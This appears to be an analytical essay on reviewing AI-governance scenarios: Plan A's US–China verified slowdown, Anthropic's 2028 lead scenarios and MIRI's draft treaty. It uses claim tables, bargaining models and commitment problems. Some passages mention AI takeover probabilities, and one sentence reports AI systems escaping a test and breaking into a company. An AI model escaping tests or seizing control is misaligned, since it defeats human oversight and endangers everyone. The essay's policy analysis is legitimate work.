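The critic who quoted the 2031 passage complained of not knowing "what parts of the scenario are predictions and which ones are hopes". In the story, the Consortium, the group of nations that runs the deal, makes one wise decision after another. The critic could not tell whether the team expects this of a body dominated by powerful states or merely hopes for it. A reply defending the plan had argued that a consortium with real democracies in it is far less dangerous than a single dictator. The critic doubted that China would join a body in which democracies could outvote it, and asked whether the influence of smaller democracies was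 a predicted result of the plan or a bonus that might never come.

Labeling the claim about the democracies' influence would settle that question. If it is a conditional prediction, the scenario should include a probability and a reason why China would accept that influence. If it is a stipulation, the plan depends on one more condition, and people who campaign for Plan A have to campaign for that condition too. If it is an illustrative detail, nobody should use it to defend the plan against the charge that it concentrates power.

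Mowshowitz thinks this confusion is inherent in scenarios, because any story has to choose one path and mix hope with realism. I agree that the story has to do this, but its writers can put the labels in a table beside it without changing the prose.

Labels would not resolve the critic's main objection, which is to the plan itself. The critic objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes between governments except for leaders to threaten each other. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. Authors can also misuse labels. A team whose prediction fails could say afterwards that it was only a stipulation, which is another reason to date the table.

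### Finding the load-bearing claims

To find out whether the case for a policy depends on a claim, a reviewer replaces the claim with its opposite, or with the far end of its range, and uses the dependencies column to find every other claim that has to change. The case depends on the claim if the policy no longer looks better than its alternatives. A worse outcome under the policy isn't enough to show this, because the same change may make the alternatives worse too.

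The date on which AI takes over AI research is a good claim to start with. *AI 2040* puts it in 2030 if nobody intervenes, a year after the story's deal. But according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's own median is the end of 2028, before a president elected that November would take office. If he is right, the deal comes too late. The story's schedule therefore depends on this date, but the recommendation itself does not, since the AI Futures Project wants governments to start soon because it doesn't know how much time remains.

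Some parts of a plan are less essential than they seem. Plan A bans further advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kokotajlo told the critic that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban. According to another reply in the discussion, terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but the defences built in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent the worst. Without the ban, then, the plan depends on the claim that these defences will work, which was a minor claim while the ban was in place.

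For other claims, reviewers need a number. Forethought points out that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 under the deal. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times the compute would make it roughly ten times faster. Suppose going from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year without the deal. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and nobody had destroyed the new data centres, it would take about five weeks. Kokotajlo still says that Plan A could go ahead without the arrangement for destroying the data centres, but at greater risk. A reviewer may want to know how much greater, which depends on how likely the deal is to break down.

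A reviewer also has to look for unstated assumptions. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario neglects the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, although it has legal powers that might allow this and voters might like it. The reader asked the team at least to list its political assumptions. Plan B includes something similar to a takeover. As Hamamoto describes it, a single project, ultimately under the president, absorbs the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American companies. In Plan A, however, the companies stay private. If Washington took them over in 2028, before any deal with China, one president would control all the leading AI systems, which is the danger Kokotajlo sees in having every leading company in one country. Plan A addresses that danger by spreading the technology to other countries,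 but only after the deal. "The companies stay in private hands until 2029" should therefore have its own row.

People outside the team can also do this kind of testing. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, invites scenarios that vary any of the plan's listed assumptions. One suggestion is a version that restrains AI mainly by limiting compute, which would leave much less compute available if the deal failed.

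### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

The same method works on a policy with nearly the opposite aim. Plan A lets other countries catch up, whereas Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China. Its essay *2028* (2026) contains two short scenarios, one in which the United States and its allies are far ahead in 2028 and one in which China is only a few months behind.

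The central claim is that if the United States and its allies act now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic attaches two conditions to this claim, though people often repeat it as if it were only about export controls on chips. The first is that governments stop Chinese companies from smuggling restricted chips or renting them abroad, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is that governments curb distillation attacks, in which a company uses fake accounts to collect an American model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them.

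| Claim | Label | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia | Observed fact | A *Financial Times* report | Data-centre and company records |
| Huawei's chips add up to 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | Conditional prediction | An analysis of both firms' product plans | Production figures |
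| Governments close the loopholes and curb distillation | Recommendation; a stipulation in the first scenario | Anthropic | Nothing; ask what happens if they do only half of it |
| With tighter controls, America has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector | Conditional prediction | One outside study | A count that includes rented and smuggled chips |
| The United States then leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Conditional prediction | Anthropic's judgement | A gap that stays at several months after the loopholes close |
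| A large lead makes China readier to cooperate on safety | Conditional prediction | Anthropic's judgement | Talks that go better when the two are close |

Anthropic presents the Huawei figures as evidence of the current situation, but they come from plans for chips that Huawei had mostly not yet made, so they belong with the predictions.

The weakest step is from the fourth row to the fifth. Anthropic doesn't explain how 11 times the compute becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months. When Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed tariffs, they used a growth rate of fourfold a year for the computation behind the largest AI, which allows a crude conversion. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the compute is a year behind and a country with a sixteenth is two years behind, so an elevenfold gap is about 21 months, inside Anthropic's range. This conversion treats a country's total compute as a measure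 of its largest training run and ignores differences in algorithms and talent, so it shows only that the figure is reasonable.

The conversion is more useful for seeing how the lead changes when one claim changes, and it shows that the lead depends heavily on the claim about rented chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. If rented chips cut the American advantage from elevenfold to fourfold, the lead falls from 21 months to 12. If they cut it to twofold, the lead falls to six months, which is roughly what Kokotajlo estimated it to be in August 2026.

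If the American lead was six months in August 2026, a lead of 12 to 24 months by August 2028 also implies that Chinese companies would move at between a quarter and three quarters of the American pace. Over those two years, they would cover only 18 months' worth of American progress if the lead reached 12 months, and only six months' worth if it reached 24. That would be a big change for companies that have so far stayed close. A lead can grow by at most one month per month, so if it were still six months in August 2027, it could not exceed 18 months by August 2028.

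The two scenarios also differ too much to isolate the policy's effect. Washington tightens its controls in the first, but leaves the loopholes open and loosens some controls in the second. A third scenario, with the May 2026 controls unchanged, would show how much of the difference comes from the tightening Anthropic recommends.

The source column should record that Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. Its claims may still be right, but someone without a stake should check them. Anthropic applies such caution unevenly. It suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy, but it believes Chinese executives who say the controls hurt, even though their wish to buy the chips gives them an interest in the policy too.

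A claim table for Plan A would have the same last row as Anthropic's. Both policies rely on China being more willing to negotiate when it is behind, so evidence on that claim would bear on both. Kokotajlo has conceded that his team's argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, although Washington might then want one more. The policies differ on the size of the lead. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down for safety without an agreement.

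### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

Taking claims out of the story also protects reviewers from the error of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

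Experts make the same mistake about world events. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, and the two events together seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

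The two psychologists had proposed an explanation the year before, in *The Simulation Heuristic*. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. Scenario writers try to make events easy to imagine, so a good writer will tend to make a policy's success seem more likely than it is, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Critics who write vivid stories of failure likewise tend to make failure seem more likely than it is.

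The 1983 experiments also suggest a partial remedy. When respondents estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the larger figure. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Reviewers might therefore do better if asked "in how many of 100 cases would China accept?" instead of "how likely is it that China accepts?", and better still if they answer before reading the scene in which China accepts.

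### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a policy succeeds only if five things happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent.

The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" is essential. Suppose instead that the five steps are moves by the American and Chinese governments, and that all of them depend on whether the leaders are really afraid of AI. There is an 80 per cent chance that they are. Each step has a 96 per cent chance if they are afraid and a 16 per cent chance if they are not, so its overall chance is still 80 per cent (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.16). Multiplying those five overall figures again gives 33 per cent, but the real chance that all five steps happen is about 65 per cent, because all five are much likelier if the leaders are afraid. If we knew only that each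 step had an 80 per cent chance, and not how the steps were connected, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 80 per cent.

This was the flaw in Marcus's calculation about *AI 2027*, and it is why the confidence column should hold a probability that assumes the row's dependencies. Even a forecaster who does this can go wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less into a series of necessary steps. It estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, with figures from 16 to 95 per cent, and multiplies them to get 0.4 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the product is too low if AI can reach the goal by a route that skips one of the steps. It is also hard to imagine fully a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. For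 example, a world with AI that could do most human work would have a great many new researchers to work on the remaining problems.

Plan A provokes the same instinct. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, felt on first reading that "too many low probability things" had to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem more than a fault in the plan. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, argues that it would still do a lot of good if it were carried out partially or badly, because most of the benefit comes from verification and very strong transparency. If so, a reviewer should multiply only the probabilities of the claims that the plan's success depends on. Including the claim that governments also put data centres in Mongolia and Canada would underestimate the chance that the policy works.

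### The authors' own probabilities

Hamamoto reports the team's numerical estimates for its plans, taken from a supplement in which Eli Lifland compares them. The first column below gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. The other two give Lifland's median estimates of the outcome if a government attempts the plan from early 2029. "Takeover" means that AI systems with goals of their own seize control.

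| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company burns its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan S, the shutdown, has no row because the supplement counts it under "Other".

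In August 2026 the host of the Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20, after OpenAI's systems escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this. The earlier figures fit Hamamoto's table, but the new figure for Plan A is above the table's range. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)". This claim is broader than Plan A alone and should have a higher probability, so a reader who quotes either range should say which claim it refers to.

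Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. According to the supplement, the recommendation depends on the broad conclusions, not the specific numbers. Reviewers can easily test this against the table, where Plan A would still be ahead of the other plans if his estimate of a great future under it fell from 42 to 26 per cent. A mistake about how hard alignment is would also tend to lower all the estimates together without changing their order. A mistake about China would threaten the ranking more, because Plan A depends on Chinese cooperation far more than the others do.

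The two outcome columns also differ by 30 percentage points for Plan A. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then in 30 out of 100 cases, people keep control of AI and the future still isn't great. A claim table that covered only AI alignment would miss nearly all of those cases, which might include a dictatorship or a war.

Plan A's authors disagree most about the alternatives to it. By Hamamoto's account, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A all lie between 70 and 81 per cent. Under Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at about 70 per cent and Greenblatt at about 20. So for Larsen and Kokotajlo, Plan A improves the odds of avoiding one by at least 40 points. For Greenblatt, it improves them by at most one point if the two sets of figures assume the same conditions, and he must then prefer it mainly for other reasons, perhaps how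 it spreads power. Larsen and Kokotajlo's case for Plan A therefore depends on the claim that a slowdown of a few months would not be enough to make AI safe, while Greenblatt's hardly does.

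## Specifying how an agreement would be reached and kept

Almost everything in Plan A after 2029 depends on one agreement between two governments that don't trust each other. "China accepts the deal" takes up a single row in a claim table, but it hides dozens of decisions by people who could each refuse. For every step of a negotiation, a reviewer needs to know:

- who proposes the step, and what prompts them to
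- what each side gains and what it gives up
- what each side would do without a deal, and how well it expects to do
- who at home has to consent, and under what legal authority
- which concessions come first, and whether the side that makes them can take them back
- who decides when the parties disagree about what the agreement requires
- what follows a violation, and who decides that there has been one
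- how a party leaves, and what it keeps.

One line on each is usually enough to show where a story has skipped something.

### Where the talks stand

The first step has to start from the two governments' real position, which changed substantially in 2026. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. In September officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that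 a new dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls are still open.

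At the end of 2026 the two governments have a channel for talks and, at least on the American account, a principle about military decisions. Plan A needs each government to have inspectors in the other's data centres by 2029. Friedman prefers a gradual path and lists measures that could come first: crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, notifications, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, managed access to declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return. The governments have started on the first two. A believable route to 2029 would probably include a trial visit to one civilian data centre in each country by 2028. Plan A relies instead on a series of AI scares that convince Washington it is losing control. That could work, since governments do move faster in a crisis, but the scenario then needs to include how bad the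 scares are and why Beijing interprets them the same way.

### The terms of the 2029 deal

Alexander describes the deal in the order it takes effect. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They locate the existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Once research resumes, the governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country regulates its own companies, everyone can check what the others are doing, and there is no global regulator. Countries that join later have little say, but they get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

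| Item | Plan A | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The American president, after several AI scares | Would one scare be enough? |
| American gains and costs | Gains assurance that China is not racing; gives up its lead and its companies' secrets | Who compensates the companies? |
| Chinese gains and costs | Gains an enforced tie and access to research; gives up secrecy | Do inspectors enter sites linked to the military? |
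| Without a deal | America stays narrowly ahead, and both may lose control of AI | What if China is catching up? |
| Consent at home | Stipulated for America | Which offices sign, and under what law? |
| Order of concessions | Chip supply, declarations, relocation, then a joint ceiling | What has each side lost if the deal fails after six months? |
| Disputes | The leaders bargain | What may companies do in the meantime? |
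| Violation and exit | Exposure, then a threat to data centres abroad | Is there a smaller penalty? |

The last four rows cause most of the trouble, but the deal also has to be one that both governments would want.

### The bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal. Suppose that advanced AI will bring benefits worth 100 points for America and China to divide, and that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Both governments think a race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that if it doesn't, America will take 70 of the 100 points and China 30. Racing is then worth 35 points to America and 15 to China. A deal with inspections cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, so on average there are 90 points to share. America gains from any deal that gives it more than 39 per cent of the benefits, and China gains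 from any deal that gives America less than 83 per cent, so the bargaining range is every split between those two figures.

The range moves when beliefs change. In the table, a government that doesn't fear a race puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and China expects 60 of the 100 points if it thinks it will win.

| Beliefs | Racing, to the US | Racing, to China | Deal, in total | American shares both would accept |
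|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments fear a race | 35 | 15 | 90 | 39–83% |
| Only Beijing fears a race | 56 | 15 | 90 | 62–83% |
| Neither fears a race and each expects to win | 56 | 48 | 90 | None |
| Both fear a race, but there are no inspections | 35 | 15 | 45 | None |

Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up, so it offers a nearly equal split. Washington would accept that if it feared a race as much as Beijing did. If Washington were less afraid than Beijing, it would hold out for a share of at least 62 per cent.

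Friedman's main objection is that verification cannot create a bargaining range when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. That is true when each government expects to win, because racing is then worth 104 points to the two of them together and even a perfectly verified deal is worth only 90. But verification can create a range when the obstacle is fear of cheating. In the last row, each government expects the other to cheat, so a deal is worth only 45 points and no split satisfies both. Inspections raise the deal's value to 90, and some splits then satisfy both. Whether Friedman's objection holds therefore depends on how confident each government is of winning and how much it fears cheating, which specialists on each government can at least debate.

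He also thinks Plan A is wrong about what would change Beijing's mind. He reads its FAQ as suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party has not yet grasped how important superintelligence is and will change its mind when it does. But Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect. In the example, inspections would then be a drawback in themselves for China, which would want a larger share to compensate.

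Some evidence suggests that Chinese views of the danger are changing. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people intended and which might endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, though, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

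*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical essay that quoted the 2031 scene, doubts that China will feel it is falling behind. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. It argues that a rising power would have to become very frightened in a few years to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. Besides making the concession already mentioned, Kokotajlo replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

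That reply works if both governments agree about who is ahead. If China's expected share of the benefits rises by 20 points and America's falls by 20, there is still a wide range of deals that both would accept. That range disappears when both governments are optimistic about their own share, which can easily happen when rivals keep their research secret. Plan A would fix this by making research public, but only after the governments had signed. A scenario could have them compare their systems on agreed tests before they negotiate.

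Another way to open the range is to make having no deal worse for the other side. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. In the example where each side expects to win, the threat would have to cut the value China places on racing from 48 points to below 34. A threat that large could also persuade Beijing to race.

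### The commitment problem

Two governments can both prefer a deal and still fail to make one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes one reason, the commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

In an equal split of the 90 points, each side gets 45. Suppose a breakthrough in 2033 would make leaving the deal worth 60 points to China and leave America with 20. China would then have a reason to leave, whatever it had promised in 2029. If America foresees this, it will race at once, because it would get 35 points from racing and only 20 from a broken deal. Both sides would then do worse than the 45 points each would have had from a deal that lasted.

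The order of concessions can make this worse. In Plan A, the United States gives up its lead by publishing its research, which it cannot take back. A Chinese company that read the American papers in the first month would keep what it had learned even if China left the agreement in the second. China's main concession is restraint, which it can stop at any point. A writer could reduce the problem by having the United States release its research in stages, each after a round of successful inspections. Washington would like this order and Beijing would object to it, because the United States could withhold the remaining research if China stopped complying.

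In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon contends that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other's weapons even with artificial general intelligence. If he is right, losing the AI race would be less disastrous for China than Plan A assumes, and China would have less reason to sign. But a country would also gain less by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would be easier to keep.

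### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the commitment problem by ensuring that a country that left the deal would have far less compute for racing ahead. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The new data centres are in Canada and Mongolia so that the rival's forces can reach them quickly. An attempt to seize one country's sites would end with both countries' sites destroyed. Either government can therefore destroy the other's newest compute, but would lose its own.

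The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. Nuclear deterrence relies on missiles that survive a first strike. The data centres couldn't survive one, so Friedman expects that governments would be tempted to act first under the arrangement, particularly during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar shows everyone when missiles are in the air, whereas governments would have to rely on the opinion of experts, who are known for disagreeing, to identify a dangerous AI project.

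Its author also argues that a government might threaten the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If America's economy depended more on AI than China's did, China could gain a relative advantage by destroying both countries' compute. Beijing might also worry about an unstable American president. The word "mutually" therefore implies that both countries would lose about as much in every year from 2030 to 2040, so a scenario should estimate those losses year by year. It should also include a crisis over something else, such as a blockade of Taiwan, and show why neither government threatens or attacks the data centres.

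The threat gives each government a reason to keep only the promises that the other wants kept. Plan A promises citizens that AI companies will not retain records of some private conversations. If both governments broke that promise, neither would have much reason to punish the other. One commenter argued that any plan has a similar version in which the governments also take more power for themselves, and that they can agree on that version instead. Kokotajlo answered that the other plans have the same weakness, and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in more companies and more countries, with more of it in public view. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it still leaves nobody to enforce the promise to citizens.

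### Consent at home

No country really has a single set of preferences, although the analysis so far has treated each as if it did. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam, another political scientist, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other and each must then win approval at home. A country's win-set is the set of deals its domestic players would approve, and an agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate will accept nothing else, but if both win-sets are small there may be no deal. Putnam also pointed out that a government can break its word involuntarily if it signs in good faith and then loses the ratification vote.

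In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The treaty came into force 22 months after the decision to negotiate, although the two sides had already been inspecting each other's weapons for years under earlier treaties. At that pace, a treaty proposed in early 2029 would take effect near the end of 2030, the year in which AI takes over AI research in the scenario if nobody intervenes.

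A president can make an agreement faster without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can leave it just as quickly, as Donald Trump did in 2018. Congress could also pass an ordinary law approving the agreement, which takes a majority in both houses and is harder to undo than a presidential signature. Plan A's deal has to outlast at least two presidential elections, so the legal route affects how long it is likely to survive.

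After signing an agreement, the president must also be able to carry it out. Friedman points out that in the US, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the states influence energy and construction. He thinks Plan A assumes that the US government can command industry as China's does, and that China would be as open to auditors as the US. The scenario stipulates that America acts wisely, which covers the president's willingness to sign, but a wise president could still lose in court. Reviewers can't tell how likely that is until the scenario names the law the president is relying on.

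Other countries have to consent too. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all make things the chip industry needs, and Friedman expects each of them to bargain for exemptions, access or security guarantees. Canada would have to accept Chinese data centres placed there so that the American military could easily reach them. The scenario needs to explain why a Canadian government would want these data centres and why the next government would keep them.

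### Settling disputes: the 2031 example

The other main charge in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A has no decision procedures. The plan explains at length how each government would monitor the other and how each could destroy the other's compute, but it has almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. The 2031 dispute over a Chinese company's research on continual learning ends only after the leaders threaten each other and Xi agrees to a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

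Compared with the list at the start of this section, the scene lacks a rule for what happens while the leaders argue. Each country regulates its own companies, and the Chinese regulators see no problem, so the company can presumably carry on. A three-month argument would give it three more months of results, all of them public. Delay therefore favours China, and Xi has a reason to prolong the call. In Alexander's account, both countries raise the ceiling on capabilities together, which suggests a possible rule. If the ceiling covered training methods as well as finished systems, nobody could use a new method until both governments agreed. Delay would then favour whichever government wanted the ban, and the scene would probably end differently.

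Kokotajlo defended the loose arrangement as better than the present and invited others to propose a better one, which he said the team would gladly adopt if it worked. He may well be right about the comparison with the present, but the critic was also asking whether anyone would sign. A senior official in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one, a rival who can cripple the economy, and would first want to know how the two sides would settle disputes. Nobody in the exchange answered that point. The critic suspects the arrangement lacks a procedure for settling disputes because any procedure that suited Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote.

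Procedures are not a complete answer either, because a great power can disable a court it dislikes. The critic's model is the World Trade Organization, whose system for settling disputes is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A modest procedure would still help in 2031. For example, a dispute could suspend the method in both countries for 90 days while a joint technical panel reports, and the suspension could then lapse unless both governments renewed it. A reviewer could say who gains from each part of that rule, but could not do so if the scenario said only "they bargain and threaten".

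### The same problem written as a treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, took the opposite approach in November 2025 and drafted an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so its policy is closer to Plan S than to Plan A. The full text comes with a commentary that relates it to existing agreements. Other appendices cover a staged route to the full agreement and what governments and others could do now.

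The draft measures training in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform while they train a model. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new model of that size would be illegal. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. Members can use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that stay outside the agreement, and can disrupt dangerous projects there if necessary.

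Lawyers can test a text like this in detail, which they cannot do with the scene in Plan A. They can ask whether a company could stay legal by training ten models at 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and merging them. American lawyers can ask whether a ban on research into algorithms would survive a First Amendment challenge, and international lawyers can ask when "disrupt" would amount to an unlawful use of force. They can also work out what happens when the council's two members disagree. Neither can outvote the other, but if changing a rule takes both, a deadlock leaves the old rule in place. Learning after release would probably fall under the research ban, so in 2031 the Chinese company would have to stop while the leaders argued.

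The agreement's text is much less help in judging whether anyone would sign it or what would happen to it over time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that their agreement would give up the American lead, a concession Friedman expects Washington to refuse. They also expect models trained at the limit to be more capable by the time the agreement takes effect, because algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would do what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The council could lower the limit, but a writer whose scenario covered those three years would have to say whether China would agree to a cut that made some of its companies' planned models illegal.

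Scher and colleagues' figures also show why other countries matter. They estimate that an American pause would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would probably give a couple of years. A story can show which countries join during those years and what they get in return. It could also come with two pages of terms and cite the relevant term whenever the parties make a decision.

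### What happens if the deal breaks down

Friedman reports that Plan A's analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves a 52 per cent chance of avoiding both, so if the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.52^(1/10), or about 6.3 per cent.

Assuming a constant risk is convenient but not very plausible. The danger might be greatest at the start, while the monitoring equipment is new and opponents in both capitals are looking for a reason to quit. It might instead grow as AI becomes more powerful and the reward for cheating rises. Some dates are clearly riskier than others. In the autumn of 2032 an American presidential election will coincide with a Chinese Party congress, and Xi will turn 80 the following year. The table compares three patterns of risk that each add up to 48 per cent.

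| Yearly risk | Breakdown in years 1–4 | Breakdown in years 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% throughout | 23% | 25% |
| 15% for two years, then 4% | 33% | 15% |
| 3% for five years, then 9.5% | 11% | 37% |

The timing matters because of the objection about stockpiled compute raised by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Almost every breakdown in the right-hand column would happen after the hundredfold growth in compute that worries him. The same estimate of 48 per cent can therefore describe a fairly safe plan or a very dangerous one, depending on the timing. Lawfare put Davidson's feedback to Kokotajlo, who holds that destroying the new data centres would remove most of the danger.

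How much compute this would remove depends on how much of it is abroad. If all the growth since 2029 is in Canada and Mongolia, and both governments destroy it, each returns to roughly its 2029 compute. If a tenth of the growth is at home, about 11 times the 2029 compute remains, and by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb AI research would then run about three times as fast as it would have in 2029. Companies would constantly press their governments to allow a little more building at home, so the share of growth at home belongs in the claim table.

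The 48 per cent also needs to fit the team's other estimates. Eli Lifland gives a 28 per cent chance of an AI takeover if a government attempts Plan A. Even if all those takeovers followed a breakdown, only 58 per cent of broken deals would lead to one (28 divided by 48). He gives 75 per cent for a race without any deal. On these figures, a failed Plan A is still safer than never trying it, which is close to the opposite of Davidson's concern. The years of slower progress might produce enough safety research to outweigh the stockpile, or many of the deals counted in the 48 per cent might be impaired but still do some good. The team should say which explanation it relies on, and give separate figures for collapse and impairment.

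Agreements between great powers also end for reasons unrelated to cheating. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it, and better inspections would not have removed either obstacle.

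Even when the problem is cheating, good evidence may not settle the matter. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan for making violations visible and costly, but argues that leaders can still explain the evidence away. This happened with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States did not withdraw until 2019. Leaders have reason to judge an excuse by whether they want to keep the deal, not by how convincing it is.

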